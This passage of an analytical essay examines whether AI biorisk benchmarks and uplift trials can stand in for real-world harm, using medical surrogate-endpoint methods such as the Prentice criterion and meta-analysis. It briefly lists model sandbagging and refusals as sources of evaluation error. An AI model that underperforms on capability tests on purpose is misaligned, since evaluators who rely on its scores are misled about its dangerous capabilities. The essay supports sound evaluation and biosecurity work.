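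*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous capability exists. A low score from a poorly elicited model does not settle whether the model has the capability, and the developer can test more thoroughly or limit access in the meantime.

### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Outsiders cannot judge any of this from a score alone. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to set out what else a developer should publish. They took advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups.

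| Group | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Threat | The capability and type of attacker the test concerns; which scores would be strong evidence for or against the capability, and whether the developer set them in advance; a sample question |
| Construction and scoring | The number and format of questions; who wrote the answer key and how anyone checked it; who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
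| Elicitation | The versions tested; which safeguards were active and how hard testers tried to get around them; the effect of refusals; prompts, tools and limits on computing |
| Results | Suitable summary figures, usually the average and best scores; margins of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How people scored, who they were and how the testers recruited them, or another point of comparison |
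| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and what evidence would have changed it; predictions about future performance; the time allowed to interpret results before release; notable disagreements |

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed at the time, and all three predated the standard. None gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or the specific results that would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others, although the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than Gemini.

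Companies have some reason to withhold details of elicitation, because these can help attackers and competitors. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body that publicly vouches for them. Outside testers can also publish their own findings, as SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from models before release, did for GPT-5.5.

STREAM grades how developers report a test, not the test itself. A developer could meet all 28 criteria with a badly designed benchmark, though readers would then have enough information to recognize the bad design.

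### When a ranking is enough

Many flaws in a test matter less if a decision depends only on which of two models is more capable. Koyejo's main evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it in 2019, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can rank models well even if its scores are a poor measure of how capable each one is.

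A developer needs only a ranking to choose between two training methods or to decide which models to put through an expensive uplift trial first. If the ranking is wrong, the developer wastes time and money but can usually recover. A decision to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold depends on the score itself, and if the score is wrong, other people may suffer. Koyejo thinks regulators have the hardest task, because they often cannot try a system out before deciding and companies have an incentive to optimise for whatever test the rules specify.

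The argument that a new model is safe because it scores below an older one also seems to need only a correct ranking, which the test can provide only if its errors affect both models in much the same way. The new photographs were harder for every ImageNet model, whereas refusals, leaked questions and sandbagging vary from one model to another. A new model with stricter safety training could rank below its predecessor on a dangerous task because it refuses more often, even if it is more capable. Koyejo likewise warns that the ImageNet result does not extend to contamination, saturation or cases where some models are trained more towards a test than others.

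The cutoff in the virology example is also a ranking, since it compares the model with practising virologists. Weak elicitation lowers the model's score but not the virologists', so a model that could outperform them may still fall below the cutoff.

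## The Prentice criterion and what it asks of an evaluation

A test can measure ability accurately and still be a poor guide to harm. Medical researchers long treated a surrogate as good enough if it was closely correlated with the final outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter rule: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the final outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the final outcome. The definition is then

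P(S | Z) = P(S) if and only if P(T | Z) = P(T)

P(S | Z) is the distribution of the surrogate among people who had a particular treatment, and P(S) is its distribution among everyone in the trial. If the two are equal, the treatment makes no difference to the surrogate. The definition covers only whether there is an effect, not how large it is.

### The four conditions

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out the usual list of conditions for checking a surrogate against trial data:

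1. P(T | Z) ≠ P(T): the treatment affects the final outcome.
2. P(S | Z) ≠ P(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
3. P(T | S) ≠ P(T): the surrogate helps to predict the final outcome.
4. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S): once researchers know a person's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the person had tells them nothing more about the final outcome.

The fourth condition is the one people usually mean by "the Prentice criterion". Its importance comes from an equation that holds in any trial:

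P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S, Z) × P(S | Z)

The sum runs over all possible values of S. If condition 4 holds, the first term does not depend on Z, so the treatment can affect the final outcome only by changing the surrogate.

A developer relies on condition 4 when it releases a model because volunteers did no better on a test with the model than without it. Inferring danger from higher test scores requires condition 3 as well. Condition 4 is the hardest of the four to check, and wrongly inferring that a model is safe does more damage than wrongly inferring that it is dangerous.

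Prentice's own version had only conditions 3 and 4, plus a restriction that excludes treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel out. Buyse and Molenberghs show why this restriction matters when a surrogate has more than two values. In their invented data, people with low, middle and high values have the final outcome 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they get the treatment. The treatment moves people out of the middle group, so the low group grows from 10 to 30 per cent of people and the high group from 30 to 50. Conditions 2, 3 and 4 all hold, yet 56 per cent of people have the final outcome with or without the treatment. If these values were grades on an on-screen test, a developer who reported only the share of top grades would wrongly infer a large effect on the final outcome.

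As with the FDA's context of use, a surrogate that meets Prentice's definition is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might work for comparing blood pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for cholesterol drugs, which prevent heart disease by another route. Tumour shrinkage fails as a surrogate for survival if a cancer treatment has life-threatening side effects, because deaths from the side effects are unrelated to the tumour.

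AI researchers have begun to use this theory. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes using it to work out when a model's answers can replace real users in product tests. None of the works on capability evaluations cited here applies Prentice's conditions, so the application below is an inference from the medical literature.

### A worked example

Suppose volunteers with no laboratory training take an on-screen test, such as writing a protocol, and then try to do the work in a laboratory. Z is access to the model, S is passing the test, and T is success in the laboratory. Laboratory success is itself only a proxy for mass harm, so the example covers one step between a test score and that harm. All the figures are invented.

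Without the model, 10 per cent pass the test. Those who pass succeed in the laboratory 20 per cent of the time, and the rest succeed 2 per cent of the time:

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 3.8 per cent

With the model, 50 per cent pass. If a pass is worth as much as before, then

0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 11 per cent

The criterion holds, because anyone who knows whether a volunteer passed gains nothing by learning whether the volunteer had the model. But a pass might be worth less with the model's help, for instance because the model wrote the protocol and the volunteer could not fix it when something went wrong. If those who pass with the model succeed only 5 per cent of the time, then

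0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 3.5 per cent

Five times as many people pass the test, but slightly fewer succeed in the laboratory, which is a mild case of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The correlation between test and laboratory results would not reveal this, because with equal numbers in the two groups, 7.5 per cent of all those who pass the test succeed in the laboratory, against 2 per cent of those who fail it.

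In that case the test overstates the danger, but it can also miss it. If the model left the pass rate at 10 per cent but doubled everyone's chance of success in the laboratory, to 40 per cent for those who pass and 4 per cent for those who fail, the overall success rate would double to 7.6 per cent with no change in the test results.

The choice of pass mark affects whether the criterion can hold. Prentice discusses a similar choice in trials of breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of deaths. The category had to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women inside it ran the same risk. Broadening it to meet the first requirement made the second harder to meet. Similarly, an evaluation's pass mark has to be low enough that people who fail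 almost never succeed in the lab, but high enough that people who pass are equally likely to succeed there whether or not they used the model. Asking volunteers to explain and correct their protocol without the model might help meet the second requirement.

### Failing to find a difference

To check condition 4, researchers compare people who have the same surrogate result but had different treatments, and hope to find no difference in the final outcome. A small trial can easily miss a real difference. In the example where people who pass have a 20 per cent chance of succeeding without the model and a 5 per cent chance with it, suppose each group has 100 people. About 2 of the 10 who pass without the model would succeed, and 2 or 3 of the 50 who pass with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten, so by the usual standard the test would wrongly be judged to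 meet condition 4.

Buyse and Molenberghs found the same problem in a trial of interferon for a disease that gradually destroys central vision. They asked whether losing two lines on an eye chart at six months could stand in for losing three lines at a year. In 190 patients, the early loss strongly predicted the later one, and interferon made both more common. After they adjusted for the early loss, interferon's effect on the later loss was no longer statistically significant. This result is consistent with condition 4, but it would also occur if the trial were too small to detect a remaining effect.

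Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ unadjusted effect)

The unadjusted effect is the treatment's effect on the final outcome, and the adjusted effect is what remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If nothing remains, the proportion is 1, or 100 per cent. In the eye trial, the proportion was 45 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −30 to 435 per cent. If the trial had been ten times larger with the same pattern of results, the interval would have been 22 to 75 per cent, and the surrogate would have failed.

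Freedman and colleagues had faced the same difficulty in a much bigger trial, in which 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol took either a cholesterol-lowering drug or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. The drug reduced the share of men who had a heart attack or died of coronary disease from 8.8 to 6.9 per cent. Cholesterol levels after a year explained an estimated half of that effect, but the interval around the estimate ran from 7 to 591 per cent.

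They concluded that an estimate of how much of the effect a surrogate explains is not much use unless the effect on the final outcome is at least about four times its standard error (the usual measure of its uncertainty). At that size, in the most favourable case they tabulated, a study of a surrogate that explained the whole effect would have a 92 per cent chance of showing that it explained at least half, but only a 25 per cent chance of showing that it explained at least three quarters. In the example where laboratory success rises from 3.8 to 11 per cent, getting an effect four times its standard error would take more than 400 volunteers in each group.

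Buyse and Molenberghs object that anyone with such strong evidence about the final outcome hardly needs a surrogate. The objection is weaker for AI if later models help people in much the same way, because developers could then use the validated test on those models.

The proportion explained is also unreliable when the overall effect is small, and can fall outside the range of 0 to 100 per cent. *Evaluating Surrogate Marker Information using Censored Data* (2016) describes a later version by Wang and Taylor, based on what the effect would be if the treated group had the control group's surrogate values. In the example where success falls to 3.5 per cent, giving the model's users the control group's pass rate of 10 per cent would put their success at 2.3 per cent. That is 1.5 points below the control group, while the actual difference is 0.3 points, so the proportion explained is 1 − 1.5/0.3,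 or minus 400 per cent.

Measurement error is another problem. Freedman and colleagues note that a man's cholesterol varies from one reading to the next, so adjusting for a single reading removes only part of the effect that runs through cholesterol. Adjusting for a noisy on-screen test would likewise seem to remove only part of the model's effect, even if the skill the test was meant to measure accounted for all of that effect.

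### Hidden causes and principal surrogacy

A trial randomizes access to the model, but it cannot randomize who passes the test. People who pass unaided are likely to be more careful or gifted than people who pass only with help, and those qualities also help in a laboratory. As *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains, Prentice's conditions do not account for such common causes of S and T.

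Suppose that a gifted 10 per cent of volunteers pass with or without the model and succeed at the bench 20 per cent of the time, while everyone else succeeds 2 per cent of the time. The model gets another 40 per cent through the on-screen test and has no effect on anyone's laboratory work. Among those who pass with the model, the success rate is then

(10 × 0.20 + 40 × 0.02) / 50 = 5.6 per cent

compared with 20 per cent among those who pass without it. The model seems to make people much worse at the bench, when all it has done is let weaker people pass. Condition 4 rightly rejects the test here, but the comparison suggests the wrong reason.

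Common causes can also make a bad surrogate look perfect:

| Type of volunteer | Share | Laboratory success without the model | Laboratory success with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the test either way | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Passes only with the model | 40% | 2% | 10% |
| Fails the test either way | 50% | 2% | 2% |

With the model, half the volunteers pass, and those who pass succeed 20 per cent of the time on average, the same rate as those who pass without it. Those who fail succeed 2 per cent of the time with or without the model. Condition 4 holds exactly, and overall success rises from 3.8 to 11 per cent, as in the original example. Yet the model has tripled the success of the most capable volunteers without changing their test results. A developer who used the test only on such people would find no uplift.

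Frangakis and Rubin proposed a remedy in 2002, which they called principal surrogacy. It sorts people into types by what their surrogate result would be under each treatment, as the table does, and compares treatments only within each type. The treatment cannot change a person's type, so these comparisons are fair. They require that the treatment have no effect on the final outcome among people whose surrogate it would not change. The first row of the table violates this requirement. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, add that a large enough change in the surrogate should bring a change in the final outcome.

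A trial normally shows each person's result under only one treatment. Gilbert and Hudgens, who were working on HIV vaccines, suggest filling in the placebo group's missing results using a measurement, taken before the trial, that predicts how strongly each person would respond to the vaccine.

AI researchers have an easier option than vaccine researchers because a volunteer can take comparable tests with and without the model, whereas a vaccine can't be removed between tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten of their participants alternate between the two conditions, though they did this to account for differences in ability. The design is imperfect because volunteers may learn from one round to the next.

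Principal surrogacy has critics too. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) reports counterexamples by Pearl and Bareinboim, including a surrogate that meets the requirement but is useless for prediction, and another that reliably predicts the treatment's effect but fails the requirement. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guide for people planning trials, calls Prentice's conditions conceptually important but of limited use in practice. The conditions are more useful for rejecting a surrogate than for proving one, and no capability evaluation has yet been tested against them for either purpose.

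### Testing on-screen uplift against the laboratory

An uplift trial could test the criterion directly. Researchers would give both groups the on-screen test, then have everyone attempt the laboratory work, including those who failed the test. They would compare the two groups' laboratory success separately among people who passed the test and people who failed it.

The two largest recent studies each cover one half of this. Zhang and colleagues measured work on screen and found large uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured laboratory work by 153 novices and found no significant difference in completing the main sequence of tasks. The contrast is a reason to doubt that on-screen uplift carries over to the laboratory, but the studies differed in people, tasks and time allowed, so comparing them does not test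 condition 4.

Hong and colleagues also recorded whether participants reached a milestone partway through each task. The milestone could serve as S and completion as T, though only nine people completed the main sequence. A trial that finds no clear effect on laboratory success also fails to meet condition 1, so it cannot show that a surrogate captures the effect.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes validating substitute tasks differently, by assessing how similar they are to the real ones. Similarity is a good reason to choose a task, and assessing it takes far fewer resources than a trial with 800 volunteers. But a volunteer whose model writes a flawless protocol may be doing a task very similar to the attacker's and still learn too little to carry out the protocol.

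### Why a benchmark cannot meet or fail the criterion

In a trial of a single model, everyone with access has a model with the same benchmark score, and people without access have no score. Knowing the score is then the same as knowing who had the model, so condition 4 holds automatically for any benchmark, even one made up of chess problems.

HIV vaccine trials come close to this situation. Almost nobody in the placebo group has the immune response that researchers measure, because it is a response to the vaccine, and Gilbert and Hudgens accept that this makes Prentice's conditions hard to check. But vaccinated people respond to different degrees, so researchers can test whether strong responders are better protected. Evaluators can't make the same comparison among the users of one model, because the benchmark score is the same for all of them.

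Researchers can turn a benchmark into an on-screen uplift trial by giving its questions to people with and without the model. Zhang and colleagues did this with benchmarks including LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. Models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so a developer cannot simply substitute the model's score for that of a person using it. Researchers would need results from many models or many trials to validate the model's own score.

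SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that benchmarks can help to rule capabilities out. Condition 4 is meant to safeguard that inference, but a single trial cannot provide this safeguard for a benchmark. SecureBio's argument therefore depends on the test being much easier than the real task, and the argument is of little use once models outscore experts.

### Routes that bypass the score

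Condition 4 fails whenever access to the model changes the chance of harm by a route the test does not record.

Speed is one such route. A pass counts the same whether it took an hour or a week, but an attacker who works faster can make more attempts and spends less time at risk of being caught. In the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than the others, but they were not clearly faster at the other tasks.

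Persistence also matters. People taking on-screen tests are usually given a task and expected to answer, whereas many would-be attackers may give up before they begin. Hong and colleagues found that people with access to models started more of the tasks and tended to get further through the steps. A score that records only completion misses this, as does a test too short for anyone to get discouraged.

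A model might also strengthen someone's wish to carry out an attack, which is harder to study than whether it makes the attack easier. Participants in the laboratory trial reported similar frustration and effort with and without models, and those with models found them less helpful over the weeks. But the participants were volunteers doing harmless work, so we can infer very little from their reports about someone who wants to hurt people.

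The same model may also help defenders, such as health officials tracing an outbreak or software companies repairing a flaw, so harm could fall even if every attacker does better on the test. An uplift trial cannot detect this. Such trials usually assume, as Gilbert and Hudgens state, that one person's outcome does not depend on which treatment other people get, but a public release gives the model to attackers and defenders at once.

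A test can still be useful when a model also affects harm by a route the test does not measure. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that if a cancer drug's fatal side effects are unrelated to the surrogate, improvements in the surrogate can still predict longer survival. If the side effects grow with the benefit, they may cancel it. By the same reasoning, if every model speeds up attackers by about the same amount, the model with greater on-screen uplift is still more dangerous. But if help to defenders grows with uplift, the test results may be a poor guide to the net effect on harm.

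The routes that matter most for a release decision are those that add to harm while the score stays low. When a surrogate misses part of the effect, Prentice suggests adding further measurements to it. Testers could do this for speed and persistence by recording how long volunteers take, how often they try again and where they stop. But no measurement of a volunteer's performance would capture encouragement to attack.

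## Comparing effects across many trials

Prentice's conditions test a surrogate inside one trial, where a small sample or a hidden cause such as talent can easily mislead. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed comparing many trials instead. Each trial becomes one point on a graph. Its horizontal position is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, meaning the difference between the treated group and the control group. Its height is the treatment's effect on the final outcome. If α and β are these two effects, and i numbers the trials, researchers fit a straight line:

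βᵢ = a + b × αᵢ + errorᵢ

The trial-level association, r², is the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for. If r² is 1, researchers can calculate a new drug's effect on the final outcome exactly from its effect on the surrogate, while at 0 the effect on the surrogate doesn't help them predict it.

Each point represents a comparison between two randomly assigned groups, so talented people should be about equally common in both. The trials still differ in their patients, length and drugs. Buyse and colleagues see this variety as an advantage, because a relationship that holds under different conditions is more likely to hold in the next trial. They also do not require a statistically significant effect in any one trial, which removes an obstacle to checking Prentice's conditions.

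### Patients and trials

Individual-level association is how closely patients' surrogate results match their own final outcomes, after allowing for the treatment and the trial. It can be strong even when trial-level association is weak. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, describe a set of trials in which patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer, but a drug's effect on shrinkage was a very poor guide to its effect on survival. A regulator therefore could not use shrinkage to judge a drug, although a doctor could use it to judge a patient's prospects. The invented protocol test that failed the Prentice criterion had the same weakness.

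According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, agencies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for therefore give most weight to trial-level association, less to individual-level association, and least to a plausible biological explanation.

The method needs many trials. When Buyse and colleagues applied it to ovarian cancer, they had only four trials, with 1,194 patients, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit, which gave them 50 data points. The treatments' effects on the time before the cancer progressed predicted their effects on survival very well, with a trial-level r² of 0.94. The individual-level r² was 0.89. For the eye disease trial on which the earlier methods had failed, they split the data among 36 centres and got a trial-level r² of 0.69 and an individual-level r²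 of 0.48, which they judged too low.

AI researchers could split a large uplift trial among several laboratories in the same way. That might help validate an on-screen test, but it would not help validate a benchmark, because every laboratory would use a model with the same benchmark score.

The analysis can fail when there are too few trials. In simulations by Buyse and colleagues, the computer almost always found a solution to the full statistical model when there were 50 trials, but only 44 per cent of the time when there were 10 trials whose results differed little from one another.

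### The surrogate threshold effect

Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical measure than r², the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real effect on the final outcome. A drug company can use it to see how large an effect on the surrogate it needs, which it cannot learn from an r² of 0.7. Researchers find the threshold by drawing a 95 per cent prediction interval around the fitted line, the range where a new trial's result should fall 95 per cent of the time. The threshold is the point at which the whole interval lies on the side of benefit. A looser relationship between the two effects widens the interval and so raises the threshold.

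Buyse and colleagues calculated thresholds from 20 trials in colorectal cancer. In early disease, a new treatment would have to cut the risk of recurrence or death by at least 7 per cent for that reduction to predict longer survival. Because the trial of the new treatment has its own margin of error, even the cautious end of its estimate has to pass the threshold.

In advanced disease, the threshold was a 14 per cent cut in the risk of progression or death, but that figure depended heavily on one trial of 150 patients with an unusually large benefit. Without that trial, the threshold rose to 23 per cent, and the correlation between the two effects fell from 0.99 to 0.74 (r² fell from about 0.98 to 0.55). The researchers found no flaw in the trial that would justify excluding it. They concluded that a convincing validation needs treatments of varying strength, so that no single trial determines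 the fitted line.

### Bone density and fractures

Bone mineral density is the clearest example of a surrogate that passed this kind of test. Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, used patient records from 22 placebo-controlled trials of osteoporosis drugs, with 122,235 participants. For each trial, they calculated how much more hip bone density changed with the drug than with placebo, and how much the drug reduced the risk of several kinds of fracture. Not every trial measured bone density at 24 months, so the 24-month results come from 14 or 15 trials.

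| Type of fracture | Trials | r² at 24 months (95% interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral (spine) | 14 | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) | 1.43% |
| All clinical fractures | 15 | 0.71 (0.32 to 0.83) | 2.04% |
| Non-vertebral | 15 | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.72) | 2.13% |
| Hip | 14 | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.65) | 3.07% |

Suppose a new drug raises bone density by 2 per cent more than placebo. By these thresholds, it should prevent some spine fractures, but we couldn't conclude that it would prevent hip fractures. Bone density predicts a drug's effect on spine fractures better than its effect on hip fractures, even though it is measured at the hip. Part of the reason may be that hip fractures are rarer. The 14 trials recorded 837 of them and 4,402 vertebral fractures, so each trial's effect on hip fractures is harder to estimate, and noisy estimates lower r². Falls also matter. Kawaguchi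 (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, points out that a fracture depends on the force of a fall as well as the strength of the bone, and bone density measures only part of that strength.

Passing the threshold predicts some reduction in fractures, but it may be small. To predict a 30 per cent reduction in spine fractures, a drug would have to raise bone density by 3.0 per cent more than placebo, about twice the threshold. There is no agreed minimum for r², though Vilaca and colleagues cite 0.65 as a reasonable target. The r² for spine fractures exceeds this target, but its interval extends down to 0.33 even with more than 70,000 participants, because the number of trials limits the precision.

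Most of the trials tested antiresorptives, which slow the breakdown of bone. Newer drugs may build bone instead, and a line fitted to one kind of drug might not apply to the other. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) had too few trials of other drugs to fit a separate line, so it compared the results for all drugs with those for antiresorptives alone. At 24 months, the vertebral r² was 0.73 for all drugs and 0.78 for antiresorptives, with thresholds of 1.43 and 1.41 per cent. This is weak evidence that the mechanism makes no difference, because only two of the 14 trials tested other drugs, too few to change the fitted line much.

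Bone density at 12 months allowed a better test because the data included five trials of other drugs. One of these drugs was romosozumab, which both builds bone and slows its breakdown. It raised bone density by about 6 per cent more than placebo in a year, far more than any other drug, and its effect on fractures still fell within the range that the line predicted. The vertebral r² at 12 months was lower, at 0.59 for all drugs and 0.70 for antiresorptives. The team also checked three trials in which patients took a bone-building drug followed by an antiresorptive. All three passed the 24-month thresholds, and the treatment reduced fractures in each.

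Kawaguchi still expects that a drug with a truly new mechanism may need more evidence. Fluoride is an example of the risk, since it made bones denser without preventing fractures. A surrogate can also predict one outcome correctly and miss another. Odanacatib fell on or close to the line for fractures, so bone density predicted its benefit well, but Merck abandoned the drug because it increased the risk of stroke.

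### Twelve years and two million dollars

Doctors have measured bone density routinely since the 1980s, and almost every osteoporosis trial records it, so the evidence needed to validate it already existed, but putting that evidence to use still took twelve years. A group of academics founded the project behind these analyses, the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as an Endpoint (SABRE), in 2013. The Institute for Progress recounts that they spent years tracing trial data through company mergers and licence deals and negotiating legal terms for each transfer. They did this alongside their teaching and clinical work, on about $2 million in total, mostly from drug companies, with some from sources such as the National Dairy Council.

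They sent the FDA their letter of intent in 2018. The agency accepted their full qualification plan in 2022 and promised a decision by January 2025, but did not give one until 19 December of that year. By then it had allowed one company, Entera Bio, to use bone density in its main trial.

The FDA qualified the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months, measured by a particular kind of X-ray scan, only for late-stage trials in post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. In its announcement, the FDA does not distinguish between spine and hip fractures, although the evidence for the two differs a good deal. Kawaguchi adds that the evidence concerns differences between groups, so it does not show that a patient whose bone density rises will avoid a fracture.

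According to the Institute for Progress, a trial that counts fractures typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants and costs more than $500 million. A trial that measures bone density instead might need 500 to 1,000 participants and cost less than $100 million.

### The same graph for AI models

Researchers could validate an on-screen test with exactly the same method used in medicine. They would repeat the two-stage trial proposed for the Prentice criterion, on screen and then in the laboratory, with a different model each time. Each trial would give one point on a graph, with the model's effect on test results on one axis and its effect on laboratory success on the other.

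To validate a benchmark, researchers would plot each model's score against its uplift in a trial on the same task. A score belongs to the model, not to individual participants, so it can't have an individual-level association with uplift, but it can have a trial-level one because scores differ between models. Comparing models therefore avoids the problem that a benchmark can neither meet nor fail the Prentice criterion in a single trial. The nearest medical equivalent would be a graph of how strongly several drugs act in a dish against how well they work in patients. The design is adapted from the medical method, and none of the AI works cited here fits a line to such data.

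A benchmark would need two thresholds. Above one score, the whole prediction interval would lie above zero uplift, which would justify adding safeguards. Below another, the whole interval would lie under the most uplift the developer is willing to tolerate, which would justify release without them. Suppose, with invented figures, that

uplift in percentage points = 0.25 × score

and that the prediction interval extends 10 points either side of the line. A score above 40 per cent would then predict real uplift. But if the developer can tolerate no more than 5 points of uplift, no score would justify release, because even a model that scored zero might give as much as 10 points. With an interval of 3 points either side, a score below 8 per cent would justify release and one above 12 per cent would justify safeguards. The same benchmark can thus be good enough for restricting models long before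 it is good enough for clearing them.

Getting the interval that narrow would take large trials. The biggest laboratory trial so far, by Hong and colleagues, had 153 participants. If about 10 per cent of each group succeed in a trial of that size, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/76 + 1/77)) ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 percentage points either way. Statisticians can allow for this noise when they fit the line, but they need many trials to do it well. Fourteen trials of this size would have about 2,100 participants between them, compared with more than 70,000 in the vertebral fracture analysis.

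### Why nobody can fit the line yet

By mid-2026, about eleven trials had compared how well people did biological tasks with and without a language model. Only two took place in a laboratory. Both tested novices, and one had just ten participants. In the rest, people answered benchmark questions, made predictions or wrote plans that experts then graded. A plan's grade and an experiment's success can't be put on the same scale, so the trials provide fewer than eleven comparable data points.

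The trials also differ in how they define a non-expert, which stages of an attack they include and how they score the results, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers gave participants the public version of a model, which refused many requests, while others used versions with weaker safeguards. Plotting results from both kinds of trial against a benchmark score would mix up differences in the models' knowledge with differences in how much their safeguards block.

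Trials measure uplift against different baselines, so a result of zero does not always mean the same thing. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the company's own model with a rival, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet alone. Two models that help novices equally would show no uplift over each other, even if both help a great deal. This comparison is useful to a developer who wants to know what its release adds to the models already available, but the result should not be plotted alongside measurements of uplift over the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions of uplift among leading organisations. OpenAI, for example, has used the word for the improvement from one model version to the next. The paper proposes 33 guidelines for such trials, partly to make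 their results comparable.

The internet is changing too. McCaslin and colleagues warn that search engines now include AI answers, and that people in the control group may use a chatbot after hours. Both problems would shrink the measured uplift even if the model were just as helpful. Both also make a trial a poor test of OpenAI's "High" threshold, which compares a model with the tools available in 2021.

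Gupta and colleagues, who work mainly at Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, had non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with and without a model. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but they confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. This suggests that, as with bone density and the two kinds of fracture, a measure may track uplift for one threat and not for another, so each threat may need its own line.

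Some researchers doubt that uplift trials should aim for this kind of precision. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small laboratory study, argues that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies. It favors describing how AI changes what people do, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Description is a sensible aim for a small study, which can still contribute a data point to a comparison across trials if it records the same outcome as the others. But developers do make yes-or-no decisions about releasing models, and a description does not show them where to put a cutoff.

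Another difficulty is that most models might give no measurable help in the laboratory, in which case the points would cluster around zero without forming a line. Buyse and colleagues encountered this problem with interferon, which did nothing for advanced colorectal cancer. In its trials, effects on progression correlated very poorly with effects on survival, although trials of other drugs later showed a strong correlation. Buyse and colleagues suggest that researchers can establish a trial-level association only with treatments that work.

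### Regular trials to calibrate benchmarks

In a personal post published by METR, one of the researchers who ran the trial with 153 novices suggests gathering the missing data points by running in-depth uplift trials about twice a year, independently of any company's release schedule. Developers would still use benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust the benchmarks.

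The proposal addresses the problem that a laboratory trial takes many weeks, while a company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Companies launched four new leading models while the eight-week trial was running. A trial meant only to judge the model it tested would usually produce its result too late. Using the trial to calibrate a benchmark is more useful, because the result applies to later models as long as the relationship between score and uplift holds.

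Skilled staff are harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work. The trial cost $1.9 million, almost as much as SABRE spent in twelve years, but SABRE used data that drug companies had already paid for. Building a benchmark can cost a similar amount. According to the post, LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test about $0.4 million. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so testing another model in the same trial adds comparatively little.

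Testing several models in each trial would shorten calibration. At two trials a year with one model each, researchers would need seven years to collect the 14 points behind the vertebral fracture result. With four models in each trial, they would need less than two. The points would not be fully independent, because models in the same trial would share a control group. Models from the same year may also have similar scores, so researchers should include some older, weaker models to get the spread of points that the colorectal study found necessary for a convincing validation.

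The objection that models change too fast still has force, because the newest model is the one most likely to score beyond the range used to fit the line. Buyse and colleagues call it a "leap of faith" to assume that a new treatment will follow the same relationship as earlier ones. In medicine, that assumption rests mainly on biology, and bone responds to a drug the same way from one year to the next, but the way people use models changes. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. If people learn to do this, a model with the same score will give more uplift next year. Saturation adds to the problem, because the newest models would get the same score however much their uplift differed.

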